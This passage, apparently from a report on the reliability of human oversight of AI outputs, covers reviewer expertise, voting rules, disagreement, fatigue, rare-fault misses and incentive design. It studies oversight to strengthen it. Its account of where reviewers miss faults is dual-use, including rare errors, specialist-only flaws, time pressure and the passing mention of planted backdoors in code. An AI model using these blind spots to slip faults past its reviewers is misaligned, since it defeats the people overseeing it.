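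The 50% threshold applies to each kind of item separately, and a reviewer whose average is above it can still be below it on one kind. Suppose 80 of 100 items are ordinary and 20 need specialist knowledge, and each reviewer is right on 90% of the ordinary items and 40% of the specialised ones. One reviewer working alone gets 80 items right, including 8 of the specialised ones. A majority vote of five reviewers gets about 86 right, but only about 6.3 of the specialised ones. The organiser pays for five times the hours and sees overall accuracy improve, while faults that need a specialist become more likely to get through.

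A different voting rule can sometimes find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Under this rule, devised by Prelec and colleagues, each person votes and also predicts how others will vote, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, but those who know the answer is no also expect most people to get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than predicted.

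In the cryptography example, suppose each generalist expects 2% of the group to reject the faulty code and the specialist expects 20%. The average prediction is 3.8%, but the actual share is 10%, so the rule selects the specialist's answer. However, one careless rejection of a sound item would also exceed a prediction of 2%. With only ten reviewers, the rule cannot distinguish an expert's correct rejection from another reviewer's mistake, so it needs a larger group with several informed people.

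### Faults that need specialist knowledge

Reviewers can match experts at finding one kind of fault and be poor at finding another. *CleanPatrick* (2025) compares how medical crowdworkers and three practising dermatologists checked a set of images for problems. The two groups agreed on 96% of the images when checking for off-topic pictures or near-duplicates. They agreed on only 67% when checking for wrong labels, which requires the medical training to spot a wrong diagnosis.

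Non-specialists also tend to rate AI outputs too generously, which leads them to accept faulty ones in review. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three systems, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, so a developer who relied on lay ratings could reward answers for being easy to read. The groups were small and the laypeople mostly young, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their exact size.

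Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found similar generosity on a subject most people would think they understand. They used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the support on 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

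Median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.33 between the experts and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, a disagreement that never occurred between two experts.

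Crowdworkers who had an hour of training still didn't match the experts. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings, another common remedy, didn't close the gap either, as one would expect if most of them share the same idea of what good support looks like. Kumar and colleagues add that the crowdworkers may simply have tried less hard.

Whether experts should be the final judges of empathy is also debatable. The people seeking support had rated the replies themselves on nine qualities, and for six of these the crowdworkers agreed with them more than the experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11 respectively. Kumar and colleagues caution that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both just be rating politely. Still, checking whether a reply follows good practice requires different reviewers from checking whether the recipient will like it.

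Web access does not make up for missing expertise on the hardest questions. GPQA is a 2023 test made up of graduate-level questions meant to be "Google-proof". To check that they were, its designers had skilled people from outside the field try the questions with web access. On the 198 hardest questions, experts with PhDs score 65% and the skilled non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

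AI models have since outscored both groups, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%. If reviewers checked that model by solving each question themselves and rejecting any answer that differed from their own, non-experts would reject about two-thirds of its correct answers and PhD experts about a third. Reviewing is usually easier than this because the reviewer can follow the model's reasoning instead of starting from nothing. Experiments on overseers who know less than the model could measure how much that helps.

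Subject knowledge lets reviewers recognise errors but does not ensure that they look for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to check AI answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The AI system's developer noticed that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it had the sequence of tests wrong and left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. But when ten other scientists checked answers about their own papers, they overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation errors until they had a list of 20 error types to check against.

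### Knowing who the experts are in advance

If expertise matters this much, an organiser will want to identify it without collecting hundreds of verdicts. The easiest way is to ask people about their expertise, but whether that works seems to depend on the questions.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI. Four of the first five did little better than guess, but the fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with a similar background, who all did well.

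| | Rarely or never wrote with AI (4 people) | Often wrote with AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

Asking people what they regularly do identified the good reviewers, but asking how sure they felt would have been almost no help. The majority vote of the five experienced people was wrong on one of 300 articles. But one of the five recognized only 16.7% of the articles from a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, as AI-written, and none of those that the researchers had also prompted it to make sound more human. That person had relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Experience with one system's faults may not help reviewers spot the next system's.

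In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) found that crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were no more accurate than others at interpreting the pronoun "they". Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, one specific person, or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Crowdworkers who had listed "English language" as an area of expertise on Prolific, a recruitment site for paid studies, were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't. Students whom Hartmann recruited locally for their good results in linguistics classes averaged 80.8%, though English was their second language.

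Only seven of these students took part, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, a subject close to that of the test. When Hartmann dropped participants who failed the attention checks and kept the more accurate half of the rest, only two of the 20 people left were students. The highest score among all 73 participants, 95.7%, was a student's, but the study gives stronger evidence that the Prolific label was uninformative than that good grades are a reliable substitute.

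In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), by contrast, self-ratings did follow test scores. Forty students used a chatbot to research three topics: the symmetry of molecules, how an operating system schedules its work, and how a company combines its accounts with those of its subsidiaries. They rated their expertise on each topic and later took a quiz scored out of nine. Self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the topic, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7.0. The gap was widest on the symmetry of molecules, where the more expert group averaged 7.3 and the novices 5.1.

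Self-ratings most likely worked in one study and not the other because the question was more specific. Park and colleagues asked about one narrow topic and defined each level. "Proficient", for instance, meant being able to apply the topic's concepts to new problems. Hartmann had only Prolific's category, which could cover anything from a linguistics degree to an interest in grammar, and attributes the result to its vagueness. It may also have helped that Park and colleagues recruited students from all three fields, which guaranteed large differences in knowledge for the ratings to reflect.

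Incentives may also have mattered, since claiming expertise on a recruitment site can bring in paid work, whereas the students gained nothing by overstating what they knew. The students took the quiz after spending 25 minutes on each topic with the chatbot, so it partly measured what they had just learned. It tested knowledge, and nobody checked whether the self-declared experts were better at catching a chatbot's mistakes.

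Park and colleagues also tried to infer expertise without asking the students. They gave a language model the text of each question a student typed and the rhythm of the typing, since people tend to type familiar technical terms quickly and evenly. When the model also had ten earlier examples from the same student, its guesses were off by an average of 0.4 levels on a five-level scale. But Park and colleagues scored the guesses against the students' self-ratings, so the method would reproduce any mistakes students made in rating themselves.

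A short trial of the actual work avoids these problems. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction*, Goel, Gueta and colleagues (2023) had seven people with medical training, from a medical assistant to an attending physician, mark the drugs and doses in hospital records. The researchers used performance on a pilot set of documents, not job title, to choose the three "experts" who would correct everyone else's work.

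The trial must be longer when candidates are closer in accuracy. Twenty articles would nearly always distinguish Russell and colleagues' two groups, which were correct about 94% and 53% of the time, but twenty items would be too few to separate people who score 81% from those who score 69%. It therefore makes sense to ask a narrow question about what people do first, then use a small trial to remove those who clearly can't do the task.

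### Items that no single expert covers

Some items take more knowledge to check than any one person has. A patient's symptoms might point to a disease of the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the blood, and no specialist is qualified to choose among all four. A cardiologist can still rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements.

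Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in their field. A yes gives the full answer. A no rules out one option. The organiser then takes the questions with a no and counts how often the AI avoided the option that the specialist had ruled out. If that share is *q*, the estimate of the AI's accuracy is

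*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

The AI picks the ruled-out option only when it is wrong. It has then chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and because the organiser picked the specialist at random, the chance that the specialist ruled out that option is 1 in *K* − 1. The AI therefore picks a ruled-out option in (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1) of cases, and rearranging this gives the formula.

With four specialists and 400 questions, about 100 will reach the right specialist by chance and get a yes. If the AI avoids the ruled-out option on 270 of the other 300, then *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, without anyone having to know the full answer to any of those 300 questions.

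Partial answers carry less information than full ones, so the organiser needs *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) exclusions to match the precision of *n* full answers, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. For every 100 full answers, that is 386 exclusions with four options and 70% accuracy, or 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they tested the method on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. On the smaller version of that dataset, the estimate from exclusions alone was 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. They recommend combining the exclusions with any available full answers, giving more weight to the more precise source.

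No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the yes and no answers from the known correct ones, so the simulated specialists never made mistakes. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If the specialists in the example failed to recognise one in five of the cases that did belong to their field, the estimate would drop from 70% to about 59% without any change in the AI.

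The method measures an AI's accuracy over many questions but usually can't determine whether a single answer is right. If the AI blames the lungs and the cardiologist rules out the heart, the AI could still be wrong. For one important decision, the organiser could ask all four specialists, since the method already assumes that each can recognise a case from their own field, but this would take four people's time for one item.

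Most AI outputs don't come with a list of possible answers, although some can be recast to include one. Yin and colleagues give the example of a software failure with an unknown cause, where the engineers responsible for each component say whether the fault lies in theirs. This works if one component is at fault, but if the failure comes from an interaction between two sound components, every engineer can truthfully rule out their own component.

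## Telling a reviewer's inability from real ambiguity

Reviewers disagree when one of them is wrong, but also when an item is unclear or when they want different things from an answer. Most methods of scoring reviewers treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong.

Two people might disagree about whether an AI's summary of a contract is good because one of them skimmed it or doesn't know what an indemnity clause does. They might also disagree because the instructions don't say whether leaving out a clause counts as a fault, or because one of them prefers short summaries, even though both understand everything. Only carelessness and lack of knowledge are limits on what a reviewer can verify. If the instructions are unclear or the two people's values differ, there may be no right verdict. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for disagreement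 where two or more views are plausible.

Researchers classify the causes differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups them by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotator, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn. *Data Annotation as Measurement* distinguishes instructions that leave the verdict open from items that contain too little information for any verdict. Its category of "error" covers people who don't follow the instructions, so it doesn't obviously include a generalist who follows them carefully but still approves a cryptographic fault.

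Reviewers can lose pay when ambiguity in a task is mistaken for inability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites research on managers who blamed workers for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them. When that many workers disagree, the more likely cause is an ambiguous task.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

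κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two reviewers independently judge 2,000 items, 5% of which are faulty. Each reviewer catches 80% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Second reviewer rejects | Second reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer rejects | 83 | 187 | 270 |
| First reviewer approves | 187 | 1,543 | 1,730 |
| Total | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |

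The two reviewers agree on 1,626 of the 2,000 items, or 81.3%. Each rejects 13.5% of the items, so two people rejecting that many at random would agree on 0.135² + 0.865², or 76.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.813 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) = 0.20.

That is a low score for two useful reviewers, largely because faults are rare. If half the items were faulty, the same two people would score 0.49. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are incompetent, and kappa in one queue is a poor guide to kappa in another. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), people and an AI model each picked the more informative of two answers. They matched 91% of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.82 because chance agreement was only about half.

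High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. The nine generalists in the earlier cryptography example agree with one another on every item, so their kappa is 1, but each misses 20 of the 30 faults. Kappa between any of them and the specialist, who catches all 30, is 0.41.

Reviewers can also give the same verdict but read the item differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain their labels for pairs of sentences, and in about 13% of cases people gave the same label for different reasons. Labels also varied on 12 items that an earlier group had labelled unanimously.

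### Four tests

An organiser can try to tell the causes apart by looking at more than the verdicts. The table shows the expected result of each test if only one cause is present.

| Cause | Same person judges again | Experts and others compared | Clearer instructions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdicts change | Depends on who tries harder | Little effect | Reviewer withdraws the verdict |
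| Lack of knowledge | Verdicts stay the same | Experts agree more | Little effect | Reason contains a mistake |
| Unclear item or instruction | Verdicts may change | Experts disagree too | Agreement rises if the instruction was at fault | Reasons rest on different readings |
| Differing values | Verdicts mostly stay the same | Experts disagree too | Little effect | Reasons are sound but the priorities differ |

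Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time. One is careless and errs at random, so a second pass will match the first on only 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²). The other lacks the knowledge needed for a fifth of the items and will repeat the same mistakes. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure whether each person gives the same answers on a second pass, alongside agreement between people. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a count of only 56 papers that report this, out of more than 80,000 in computational linguistics.

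A reviewer who changes a verdict isn't necessarily careless, because experts change their minds too. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The rescored sample may have been tiny, since 37.5% could be as few as three scores out of eight.

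Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the plot, then repeat the work between five weeks and ten months later. Kappa between the expert's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. Carelessness would probably have lowered agreement on both. The expert had also devised the seven labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the disagreement. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same plot role one step earlier or later than before, which suggests that neighbouring labels overlapped. The study covers only one reader, but it shows how a competent person can look unreliable when the categories are loosely defined.

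Comparing experts with non-experts helps show whether a task has a standard that people need expertise to recognize. In the study of empathic replies described earlier, experts agreed with one another much more than with crowdworkers, so the instructions can't have been hopelessly unclear. However, experts may agree because they learned the same convention, which may be wrong.

Rewriting the instructions tests whether the task is causing reviewers to disagree. One researcher interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, and the team couldn't tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. To increase agreement, the team decided to label longer passages, but it could then no longer count how often a stereotype was repeated, which matters because repetition affects listeners.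 Agreement can therefore rise because a task has become cruder. A fair test would randomly assign half the reviewers to the old instructions and half to the new, because people who used both might agree more the second time simply from practice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* also recommends letting people mark an item as impossible to judge.

Collecting reasons takes the most time and gives the most detail. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names and marked which ones made sense. In one example, they read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had said yes, apparently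 confusing cents with dollars, and withdrew the answer on second reading. Two others had explained that the text didn't give a maximum price, and everyone accepted that explanation.

The annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. They had given the 500 items 878 labels, counting each label once per item. For 129 of these, everyone who had originally chosen the label withdrew it. Agreement, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after people removed their own mistakes, and to 0.69 when only labels accepted by most of the other annotators were counted. The last increase is partly a result of the method, because removing labels that colleagues reject is bound to raise agreement. Some people may also have withdrawn a defensible answer after seeing that nobody shared it. Even so, an average of 1.5 labels per item survived the self-check, so much of the disagreement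 was not error. The two rounds took about 41 hours per annotator, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all annotators.

Reasons could also help when nine generalists outvote one specialist. If the specialist writes down how an attacker would exploit the code, the generalists may be able to follow the argument and change their verdicts.

People can't always explain how they judge. Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each of nine experts, using the expert's background and, in some versions, their written scoring criteria. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven experts and more accurate for only one. Some expertise may be hard to put into words, or the experts may have rationalised their scores, since they wrote the criteria after scoring. The model was also small, so it may have made poor use of the criteria.

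The model matched experts' exact scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that the easier qualities are those a reader can judge from the proposal itself. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model matched 34% of those scores even though estimating a market usually takes outside knowledge.

### Disagreement over which answer is better

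When reviewers compare two answers for training from human feedback, both are often acceptable, so the choice can depend largely on taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two sets of such choices. Reviewers' preferences diverged on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and on 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used in the empathy study, was only 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, often finding several for the same pair.

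| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A user asked the AI to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both answers interpret the request reasonably, so a reviewer who prefers either one hasn't made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than reviewers' errors.

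This is probably right for requests like that one, but less certain for pairs that differ in style. A reviewer who can't tell which of two technical answers is correct may choose the longer or tidier one, and the dispute will look like a difference in taste. The researchers assigned causes by reading the answers, without testing what the reviewers knew. They also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Up to a quarter of the disputed pairs involved errors in an answer, which some reviewers may have missed and others may have thought unimportant.

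### When the reference label is uncertain

When experts disagree, the reference label is uncertain too, which limits how well anyone can score against it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit by comparison with a coin toss. If three of five doctors say that a scan shows a disease and two say that it doesn't, the majority's answer becomes the reference label. A sixth doctor with similar training then has about a 60% chance of matching that label, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

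On a test of only ten such scans, the coin would match or beat the doctor about 41% of the time. With 100 scans, it would still do so about 9% of the time. Asking another doctor to break ties doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a different doctor might have decided the other way.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others labeled the same X-rays. Across nine possible findings, the three were right 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, and 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous. The table gives the results for one finding, whether the X-ray shows a medical device such as a tube or a pacemaker.

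| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of three other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

Google's Gemini 3 model appears nearly as good as a radiologist on the disputed X-rays, but is 26 points behind on those where the experts were unanimous. A weak human reviewer would also appear nearly as good as an expert if the organiser's test questions happened to be disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several expert verdicts on each test question and reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement.

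For a whole test, the ceiling is the average of these probabilities. When judging whether the heart was enlarged, the five radiologists split three to two on 142 X-rays, split four to one on 196, and agreed on 162. If a new radiologist matches the label on 60%, 80% and 97% of the X-rays in these groups, respectively, the expected score is about 80%. The three radiologists averaged 81%. An organiser who required 90% would have rejected people who performed as well as their peers.

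The model assumes that every expert is interchangeable with the panel. A radiologist who is better than the panel gets no credit for it, and scores worse on scans where the majority is wrong. Scoring people only on unanimous items doesn't fix this, because those items tend to be easy and they include any faults the whole panel overlooked. Scores can reflect skill beyond the panel's only when something other than opinion settles the label, such as running the code or waiting for a biopsy.

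### The case against selecting for agreement

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and object to treating people as faulty sensors that all measure one truth. They cite evidence that people are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men's ratings of street safety miss risks that women face. A statistical model may record these differences as bias or low ability, even though those people may know something the majority doesn't. Munir and colleagues add that workers who fear losing pay give the answer they think the client wants, so agreement may partly reflect obedience.

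Suppose ten reviewers judge 100 posts. Two of them recognise a coded insult in 20 posts that the other eight mark as acceptable, and all ten agree on the remaining 80. Average agreement between pairs of reviewers is 93%. If the organiser removes the two who agree least with the rest, agreement rises to 100%, but none of the remaining reviewers can recognise the insult.

One reply is to score competence only on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a program crashes on empty input. A reviewer who gets such a question wrong has made a mistake rather than expressed a minority view. The organiser would use these scores to assign factual checks. For questions of value, the organiser would choose reviewers who represent the people affected and keep their separate verdicts instead of taking a majority. This reply answers the objection well for most code review.

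Testing reviewers against reference labels works less well when a single verdict combines fact and value. Whether a post is hateful depends partly on what its words mean to the people it targets, which is a question of fact, and partly on how much offence a platform should tolerate, which is a value judgement. An organiser can ask the two questions separately, but someone still has to supply the reference label for the meaning. If that person belongs to a majority that misses the insult, the reviewers who recognise it will fail the test.

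Scores on checkable questions can also indirectly exclude people from judging questions of value. This happens when the organiser uses one qualifying test for all work and that test rewards formal education or fluent English. Keeping separate pools of reviewers avoids this but costs more.

The reply also doesn't help with items that have a right answer nobody can check yet. A reviewer who is excellent at finding bugs that tests can confirm may be poor at noticing a design that will become insecure in two years. The organiser needs to know who can judge the design, but has only reviewers' scores for finding bugs.

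## How time limits, fatigue and rare errors change accuracy

A reviewer's accuracy score averages over different working conditions, even when it comes from exactly the right kind of item. The same reviewer may have half an hour for one item and five minutes for the next, may be fresh or bored, and may have just approved two hundred correct outputs in a row. Much of the evidence on how these conditions affect accuracy comes from radiologists and from laboratory searches for hidden objects, because both produce thousands of quick verdicts that researchers can check. People who review code or long answers work more slowly, so the findings apply to them only roughly.

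### Less time, more approvals

Patent examiners get a set number of hours per application, and some promotions reduce it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that after such promotions examiners search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. Having less time therefore makes them more lenient as well as less reliable. The same effect is likely wherever reviewers need a reason to reject, because those who stop looking early find fewer reasons.

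Awan's study of open-source projects, described earlier, similarly found that code review became both faster and more permissive. This finding doesn't show how many defects get through at a given reading speed. Someone who knows the code can read it quickly and still catch a fault that a slower newcomer might miss, so lines read per hour mean little without a count of missed defects.

Whether to skim everything or check a few items properly depends on how the catch rate grows with time. The earlier team has 40 hours to check 400 items. Suppose 20 of the items are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of faults in 30 minutes. Checking 80 random items for 30 minutes each catches about three faults. If the reviewer is equally likely to spot a fault in each minute of reading, spending six minutes on each of the 400 items gives a catch rate of 28% and catches five or six. But if it takes five minutes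 to understand what an item is for, only one minute is left for finding faults, so the catch rate drops to 6% and skimming catches about one.

### Fatigue

Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, analysed test readings of mammograms by 197 radiologists at workshops, where a third of the cases showed cancer. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly passes, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 am and 71.70% between 10 am and noon. It was higher again between 2 and 4 pm, at 81.39%, then dropped to 73.95% between 4 and 6 pm. The time of day had no significant effect on how many of the cancers radiologists found.

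Tiredness that only increased through the day would not produce this pattern, though a lunch break might explain the recovery. The conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, describes 197 reading assessments, one per radiologist. The study therefore seems to have compared different people at different hours, which can't show that any one radiologist got worse during the morning.

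A much larger study of real screening, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no loss of vigilance among 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Psychologists have expected such a loss since the 1940s, when Royal Air Force observers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps began to miss more of them after half an hour. The share of cancers the mammogram readers found did not fall over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

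In about half of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and both became faster and called fewer women back for further tests as they went on. Easier cases at the end of the queue therefore can't explain the change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the experts chose their own breaks and that a mammogram, unlike a radar signal, stays on the screen until the expert decides. Most AI outputs also stay available until the reviewer decides, but someone who watches an agent work live may be in a position closer to a radar operator's.

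In Norway, the catch rate did fall slightly. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The last column below is calculated from their estimates. It shows *d*′, a measure of how well a reader tells cancer from healthy tissue, however willing they are to raise an alarm:

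*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

| Position in the batch | Cancers found | Healthy cases passed | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 |

The radiologists could still distinguish scans with cancer from those without almost as well as before, but they mostly became more reluctant to call anything suspicious. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain both countries' results the same way. The catch rates are somewhat too high because Backmann and colleagues counted only cancers that at least one of two readers had flagged. A reviewer who has become reluctant to flag faults may need only a reminder of the consequences of missing one, but a reviewer who can no longer recognize them needs to rest or be replaced.

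A few people's accuracy changes much more than these averages. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small photographs, with ten attention checks mixed in. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second hundred photographs for 18 of them, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. One worker who passed nine of the ten checks dropped to about 15% accuracy for about 20 photographs and then recovered.

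Only nine workers, 0.35% of the crowd, showed these declines, and some of the declines may be due to chance. A worker with a steady accuracy of 80% would show one that large about 3% of the time. Serious drift therefore seems rare in a short, easy task, but ten attention checks are too few to rule it out. Mou and colleagues used these workers' records to test an algorithm that sends fewer items to a person whose accuracy is falling.

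### Rare faults

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

If reviewers of AI outputs behaved the same way, then as an AI improved, the faults that get past review would fall by a smaller proportion than the faults it produces. Suppose 500 of 1,000 items are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of the faults, so 35 get through. If the AI improves until only 10 items are faulty, but reviewers now miss 30% of the faults, three get through. If reviewers still missed only 7%, fewer than one would get through on average.

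In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment two years later, but let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants looked for a tool among other objects. Without the key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of pictures with a tool fell from half to 2%. With the key, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The group with the key had missed 27% of the rare tools before making corrections, so they had often noticed the tool but answered too quickly.

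Participants took less than three seconds per picture. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. However, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that later researchers found trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare.

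Reviewers may miss rare errors more from boredom than from haste. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. Participants' minds wandered more when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the extra misses. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because their statistical models fitted almost equally well with and without one.

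One kind of fault can also be rare even when faults in general are common. In an airport-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A code reviewer who often sees small bugs may likewise overlook a planted backdoor.

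Many attempts to help people find rare targets have failed, including showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at and making them wait before answering, according to Becker and colleagues. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven changes Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. When Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets with feedback through the work, people caught more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. They improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones.

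### Paying reviewers to stay alert

A reviewer may also rationally decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to keep people checking it, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A reviewer who approves everything a reliable AI produces will nearly always be right, so rewarding correct decisions gives reviewers little reason to check.

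Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of faults. The organiser can't see effort, so they pay a bonus *R* for each correct verdict. If a share *p* of items is faulty, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.8*p*. The reviewer will check only if

0.8 × *p* × *R* ≥ $1, or *R* ≥ $1.25 / *p*

The bonus must be $25 if 5% of items are faulty, but $250 if only 0.5% are. The organiser pays the $250 on nearly every item, including all those the AI got right without help.

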